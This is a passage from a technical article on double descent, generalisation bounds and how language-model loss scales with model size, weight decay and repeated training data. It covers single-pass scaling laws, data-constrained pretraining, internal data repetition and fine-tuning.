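An earlier attempt to replace parameter counting used the curvature of the training loss. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived a measure called *effective dimensionality*,

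$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z},$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along one direction in parameter space and $z$ is a positive constant. A direction counts as almost 1 if moving along it quickly raises the loss, and almost 0 if the loss barely changes. With $z = 1$ and curvatures of 100, 100 and 0.01, the total is about 2. The measure roughly counts the parameters that the data determine.

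For ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100, effective dimensionality and test loss fell together as width increased, once the networks were wide enough to reach a training loss near zero. Effective dimensionality also tracked test loss when Maddox and colleagues varied both width and depth, as long as the training loss was low. Wide, shallow networks had high effective dimensionality and high test loss.

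The measure works less well in the simplest case, regression without a penalty, where $z$ goes to zero. Curth and colleagues noted that the measure then becomes the smaller of $n$ and $p$, so it stays at $n$ throughout the second descent. Fixing $z$ doesn't solve the problem if the features keep the same scale, because adding a feature cannot lower any of the nonzero curvatures and so cannot lower the measure.

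Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the authors of that work, made a broader case in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argued that double descent and benign overfitting do not require a new theory of generalisation, because decades-old bounds already allow for them. The bound based on the number of functions a model can express penalises every large model. A related one penalises only the function $h$ that training selects. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

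$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $P(h)$ is a weight assigned to each function before seeing the data. Giving simple functions more weight makes the bound tighter for them without excluding the rest. Wilson called such a preference a *soft inductive bias*.

One way to assign the weights is by file size. If a fixed method can store the trained model in $C$ bits, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 50,000 training examples. With 95% confidence, its test error is at most about 26% if it compresses to 10,000 bits, and about 8% if it compresses to 1,000. The number of parameters does not appear in the calculation. Wilson cites Lotfi and co-workers, who in 2022 used a refined bound of this type, called a PAC-Bayes bound, to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on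 CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

He also illustrated the idea with polynomials on three problems. A degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term did at least as well as unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 at every dataset size tested. Such a model can have both low bias and low variance, so he considered "trade-off" a misnomer.

The bounds show that a huge model can fit its data exactly and still be guaranteed to predict well. They do less to explain double descent, because an upper limit on error cannot show that models at the threshold do badly, for the same reason that it could not establish the classical U. The bounds can track the second descent if larger trained models compress better. Wilson cites evidence that they do, but leaves open why. One suggestion is that solutions in flat regions of the loss, which are easier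 to compress, take up a larger share of parameter space as networks grow.

### Practical relevance

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar argued that double descent is an edge case in deep learning, because it appears when researchers measure complexity by parameter count and should not occur with suitable regularisation. If so, explaining it in isolation would have no wider use. They still thought double descent was worth studying as a test of general theories, and credited it with prompting practical ideas such as Heckel and Yilmaz's use of separate step sizes for different layers.

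Their argument is about deep learning and is weaker elsewhere. For example, in the sensor problem Klishin and colleagues studied, a common engineering choice puts unregularised models right at the peak.

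## Which pattern do large language models follow?

When large language models train on each text about once, their loss on new text falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, following neither the U-shaped curve nor double descent. When text is scarce and training repeats it many times, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one, as on the rising side of the classical U. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero during training, and making it much stronger than usual removed this rise in loss over the model sizes that researchers tested.

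### One pass through the text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Its loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of about 5% would have a loss of 3.

Hoffmann and co-workers (2022) proposed the usual formula for this loss, known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models. For a model with $N$ parameters that trains once on $D$ tokens, it is

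$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

$E$ is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added when the model is too small, and the third is the loss added when there is too little text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the formula to 60 single-pass runs with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and 50 million to 6 billion tokens. They obtained $E = 1.84$, $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\beta = 0.43$, and the formula explained 99.8% of the variation in loss. With their constants, the formula gives a model with 250 million parameters a loss of about 3.09 after 1.5 billion tokens and 2.82 after 6 billion.

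The last two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, so the loss given by the formula always falls. The formula fits closely over such a wide range that a peak in that range is unlikely.

Single-pass training avoids the peak because the model stays far from fitting its training data exactly. Each batch of text is new when training reaches it, so the model's loss on that batch, measured before the update, estimates its test loss. Memorising a sentence helps only if it appears again.

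The training text also contains far more information than the model could store. Hoffmann and co-workers recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. If each token carries 1.84 nats (about 2.7 bits) of unpredictable information, that is about 53 bits per parameter. The models that Morris and colleagues tested could memorise only about 3.6 bits per parameter. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use much more text per parameter. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) put current practice at about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

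A model that is far too large for its data can overfit even in a single pass over it. Kim and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaplan and co-workers in which adding parameters eventually raised the loss on a fixed dataset, even with one pass.

### When text is scarce

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power developers use to train language models grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. They therefore asked how to train the best model from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation.

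They took 200 million tokens of web text, which at 20 tokens per parameter would suit a model with only 10 million parameters, and trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The first experiments kept weight decay at the standard 0.1 and used the best step size and number of epochs for each model. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, and a tenfold increase in size improved the loss by less than 0.1. As the number of epochs increased, the loss of the 300-million-parameter model first fell and then rose.

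Overfitting was probably the main cause. When every model trained for four epochs, training loss kept falling as size increased, but test loss went up. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because their largest model had 16 layers and the next largest had 24. This difference in shape may explain part of the result, but stronger weight decay made the largest model the best without changing its shape.

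The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, or about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, loss fell at every step up in size, as the theory of optimally tuned regression predicts. It closely followed

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions. The tuning had to be separate for each size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's weight decay for all of them, loss no longer fell steadily.

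The limit of 3.43 is an extrapolation from four model sizes to an infinitely large model, using a curve with three fitted constants. Curves of the same form also fitted the results for 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, so the steady improvement is better established than the exact limit.

Ensembles did better still. Kim and colleagues trained several models from different random starts and with the text in different orders, then averaged their outputs. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

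| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Measured or extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best result | 3.75 | Measured |
| Tuned weight decay, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | Measured |
| Tuned weight decay, infinite size | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters, each tuned to work alone | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| The same, tuned to work together | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
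| Infinitely many models of infinite size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

The models that worked best in an ensemble had trained for twice as many epochs as the models that worked best alone, and with half the weight decay, so each member of the ensemble overfitted more. This makes sense if much of the harm from overfitting is variance, which averaging reduces. Kim and colleagues suggested another possible reason, that each member learns different useful features of the text.

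An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single model can be trained to perform nearly as well. Kim and colleagues used eight models to generate new text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that the best weight decay was far above 0.1 at every model size they tried. With 100 million tokens, tuning lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42, and a tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 3.35. Masking random tokens in a second copy of each input lowered the largest model's loss by a further 0.03.

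Their results also exposed a weakness in the Chinchilla formula. Its terms for size and data are separate, so cutting the text from 400 million to 100 million tokens should raise the loss by the same amount in every model. In the experiments, the increase was greater in larger models. A small model cannot make much use of the extra text, whereas a large one can. Xu and colleagues therefore combined the two terms. With $U$ unique tokens, their formula is

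$$L = E + \big(A\,N^{-\rho} + B\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}\big)^{\alpha/\rho},$$

where $\rho$ controls how sharply the limit on performance switches from size to data. They fitted both formulas to the results for up to 300 million tokens and predicted those for 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 with the new formula and 0.031 with the old one. The new formula also falls steadily with $N$, so it describes well-regularised models and has no term for overfitting.

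### The cost of a repeat

Lovelace and colleagues wanted a formula that included overfitting. They trained models for up to 16 epochs and compared the results with what the Chinchilla formula would predict if every repeated token were new. The simplest version of their law adds one term for the difference:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^\beta} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U},$$

where $R$ is the number of epochs after the first. The last term is the overfitting penalty. It grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. With standard weight decay, $P$ is about 0.023, so one extra pass over 200 million tokens adds about 0.03 to the loss of a 250-million-parameter model and 0.12 to that of a model with a billion.

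In an earlier formula by Muennighoff and co-workers (2023), repeated tokens could lose their value but never do harm. On runs with more than one epoch, that formula explained 58% of the variation in Lovelace and colleagues' data, while the new law explained 95%. A version with four constants explained 99%. Its penalty grows more than proportionally with both repeats and parameters.

Muennighoff and co-workers' best-known finding is that training on the same text for about four epochs works nearly as well as training on an equal amount of new text. The new law is consistent with this for models of ordinary size. If a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter in total, spread over four epochs, the penalty is only about 0.014.

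Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced $P$ by about 70%, to 0.007. It also raised the loss in single-pass training, so strong weight decay is worth using only when the text repeats enough. Lovelace and colleagues predicted that, for 250 million tokens, it would start to help at about $3\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, and their test runs roughly confirmed this.

For a fixed number of repeats, their formula gives a U-shaped curve as the model grows. Setting its derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives the best size,

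$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha A\,U}{P\,R}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With 200 million tokens and four epochs, the best size is about 470 million parameters under standard weight decay and 1.3 billion under strong weight decay. The first figure fits Kim and colleagues' finding that 1.4 billion parameters were too many with standard settings. As $R$ approaches zero, the single-pass case, the best size goes to infinity. The penalty never falls as $N$ grows, so the formula cannot produce a second descent, which Lovelace and colleagues list as a limitation.

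### Larger models with fewer repeats

When the amount of computation is fixed, larger models are often better for repeated text, although the law seems to favour small ones. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model twice as large can be trained for only half as many epochs.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 250 million unique tokens and about $5\times10^{18}$ operations. They trained a model at each of the sizes that three formulas predicted would be best. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, predicted 280 million parameters. Muennighoff and co-workers' formula predicted 500 million, and the new law predicted 700 million. The table breaks down the loss using the constants from the four-constant version.

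| Parameters | Epochs | Cost of small size | Cost of limited text | Overfitting penalty | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 12 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 3.19 | 3.23 |
| 500 million | 7 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 3.14 | 3.17 |
| 700 million | 5 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 3.14 | 3.13 |

If all three models trained for 12 epochs, the penalty would be 0.94 for the largest and 0.28 for the smallest. But the largest model trains for only five epochs, which lowers its penalty to 0.17. The benefits of its greater size and lower penalty together outweigh the harm from processing fewer tokens.

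The advantage grew with more computation. With 500 million tokens and $2\times10^{19}$ operations, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs had a loss of 2.88, compared with 3.02 for one with 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs. Strong weight decay again favoured smaller models and more repetition. With 250 million tokens and $10^{19}$ operations, the configuration selected using the law under standard weight decay had 3 billion parameters and two epochs, and gave a loss of 3.14. Under strong weight decay, the selected configuration had 1 billion parameters and six epochs, and gave a loss of 3.01.

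Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the earlier formula, some of which came from another team's experiments. When they refitted those constants to Muennighoff's own single-pass runs, the formula favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much repeating data increases the loss of models trained without weight decay. They compared each model with one of the same size trained on an equal amount of new text. The extra loss was almost proportional to $RN/U$, which also appears in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text.

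They also explained why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. The answer depends on whether the amount of unique text grows with the model. On a fixed collection of one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique web text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed at about four.

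Chai and Xiong reached a different conclusion about how to use extra computation. They found that model size and epochs should grow together until loss stops improving, which for 500 million tokens happens at about 164 million parameters and five epochs. The two recommendations apply to different ranges, because Chai and Xiong's estimate covers runs with at least five training tokens per parameter, while the large models that did best in Lovelace and colleagues' comparisons all had fewer.

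The order of the repeats also matters. Going through the whole collection once per epoch was much better than repeating each part many times in a row, which raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text. Repetition also did more harm with computer code than with prose, which Chai and Xiong linked to how predictable code is.

The best number of passes over scarce training text depends on model size, so tests on a small model can be misleading about larger ones. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of scarce text with text that was more common. When the scarce text was mathematical, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes over it than with eight. At 520 million parameters, eight passes did better in all 12 paired comparisons, lowering the loss by about 0.5 with half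 as much training.

Larger models can still achieve steadily lower loss when the training data is repeated only a little. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes three models trained on two passes through a collection of Polish texts from before 1918. Loss fell from 3.10 with 47 million parameters to 2.90 with 107 million and 2.67 with 349 million. Each increase in size reduced the loss about twice as much as the second pass did.

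### A few texts repeated many times

Large collections of web text contain duplicates even after cleaning, so some passages may recur hundreds of times during a single pass through the data. Hernandez and co-workers (2022) repeated a small part of the training text and found that the harm rose to a peak and then fell as the number of repeats increased. They described the damage as a loss of effective model size. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) calls early results of this kind "double descent". But a peak over the number of repeats, with model size fixed, does not show what happens as the number of parameters grows.

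*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10% from a smaller pool of documents that appeared many times. The total amount of training stayed the same, so more repeats meant a smaller pool.

Test loss peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1% to 4% higher than without repetition. The smallest model did worst with about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times, and the largest with about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times.

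Loss falls so slowly with computation that making up for an increase of even a few per cent takes much more computation. At its worst, the 344-million-parameter model only matched a model trained without repetition on 67% of the computation, so repeating a tenth of the tokens in effect wasted a third of the computation. The smallest model, at its worst, matched one trained without repetition on 81% of the computation. These percentages are rough, because Chudnovsky and colleagues converted loss to computation with a three-constant curve fitted to only six runs. The peak itself does not depend on that conversion.

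To show that the peak needs nothing specific to language models, they reproduced it in linear regression. The model uses only $m$ of the relevant features, so the missing signal acts as noise, although the labels are exact. The training set contains $n$ examples that occur once and $d$ examples that occur $r$ times each. Let $C_u$ be the sum of $xx^\top$ over the unrepeated examples and $C_d$ the same sum over one copy of each repeated example. The expected test error of least squares is then

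$$\text{missing signal}\times\Big[1 + \operatorname{tr}\big((C_u+rC_d)^{-1}(C_u+r^2C_d)(C_u+rC_d)^{-1}\big)\Big].$$

The $r$ copies all have the same error, so nothing cancels and the middle factor contains $r^2$. The errors of $r$ separate new examples would partly cancel, and the factor would contain $rC_d$ instead.

A simplified case shows how this produces a peak. Suppose the model has 100 features and the 900 unrepeated examples cover all directions equally. The other 100 rows of the training set are copies of $d$ examples, which are at right angles to one another and have a squared length of 100. The trace becomes

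$$\frac{100-d}{900} + d\,\frac{900+100r^2}{(900+100r)^2}.$$

| Different examples in the pool, $d$ | Copies of each, $r$ | Added error, as a share of the missing signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 20 | 5 | 12.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 13.0% |
| 5 | 20 | 13.0% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 11.8% |

With only a few copies, each repeated example has limited influence. With 100 copies of one example, the model fits that example almost exactly, but this distorts only one direction out of 100. The harm is greatest in between, when several examples are each repeated often enough to have a strong influence. Error stays above 10% at the bottom of the table because the training set contains fewer different examples.

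The regression model explains why a peak can occur better than it explains where. In this simplified model, the worst number of copies stays the same when the numbers of features and examples all double, but in the language models it fell almost in proportion as model size grew, even though the amount of text grew too.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of examples for a particular purpose, often repeating them. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments on two models with 8 billion parameters each, using 10,000 or 15,000 examples. Loss on new examples fell for about two epochs, then rose as the models overfit. A judge's scores for the models' answers on the task held steady, but the models' general ability to follow instructions often declined. In one case, accuracy on a test of that ability dropped from 73% after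 two epochs to 34% after eight.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating data helped when teaching models to write out their reasoning. For the same number of training updates, both models tested (7 and 8 billion parameters) scored higher on difficult mathematics and science questions after more epochs on fewer examples than after fewer epochs on more examples. The two studies are compatible because a model can become overconfident, which raises its loss, and still give more correct answers.

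Neither study measured how results change across a wide range of model sizes. The nearest evidence comes from low-rank adapters, which leave the original model unchanged and train a much smaller set of added parameters. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, these adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on the task, so training more parameters brought no advantage there.

### Is there a second descent?

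With standard or no weight decay, none of these experiments found a second descent as models grew, but one was unlikely to appear in any of them. Transformers can show a second descent, as Nakkiran and colleagues found in small translation models.

A fair test needs models that are well past the interpolation threshold and train long enough to fit their data. Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter gives a rough estimate of the threshold. If each token carries four or five bits, a model needs between 220 and 280 million parameters to memorise Kim and colleagues' 200 million tokens. Their largest model had about five times as many. However, with standard weight decay it trained for only four epochs, because more epochs raised its test loss. Choosing the number of epochs this way is a form of early stopping, which can hide a peak in test loss. At four epochs, larger models still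 had lower training loss, so at least the smaller ones had not fitted the text exactly.

Chai and Xiong's models come closer in training time. They had no weight decay, and some trained for up to 64 epochs on one billion tokens. After 32 epochs, only the models with 1 and 2 billion parameters had a higher test loss than after one epoch, which looks like the rising side of a peak. But the same estimate puts the threshold for this text at 1.1 to 1.4 billion parameters, so the largest model was less than twice that size. In the misspecified regression example with 100 data points, the second descent reached its lowest point at nearly three times the threshold. Lovelace and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters on 500 million tokens with standard weight decay, but they trained the largest for only two epochs.

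*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* states that double descent generally does not appear in language models, based on studies such as those by Kaplan, Hoffmann and their co-workers. Those studies mainly concern models trained on plentiful new text, where no peak is expected. They cannot show what would happen if models of many sizes, some far beyond the threshold, were trained on the same text with little regularisation until they had almost memorised it.
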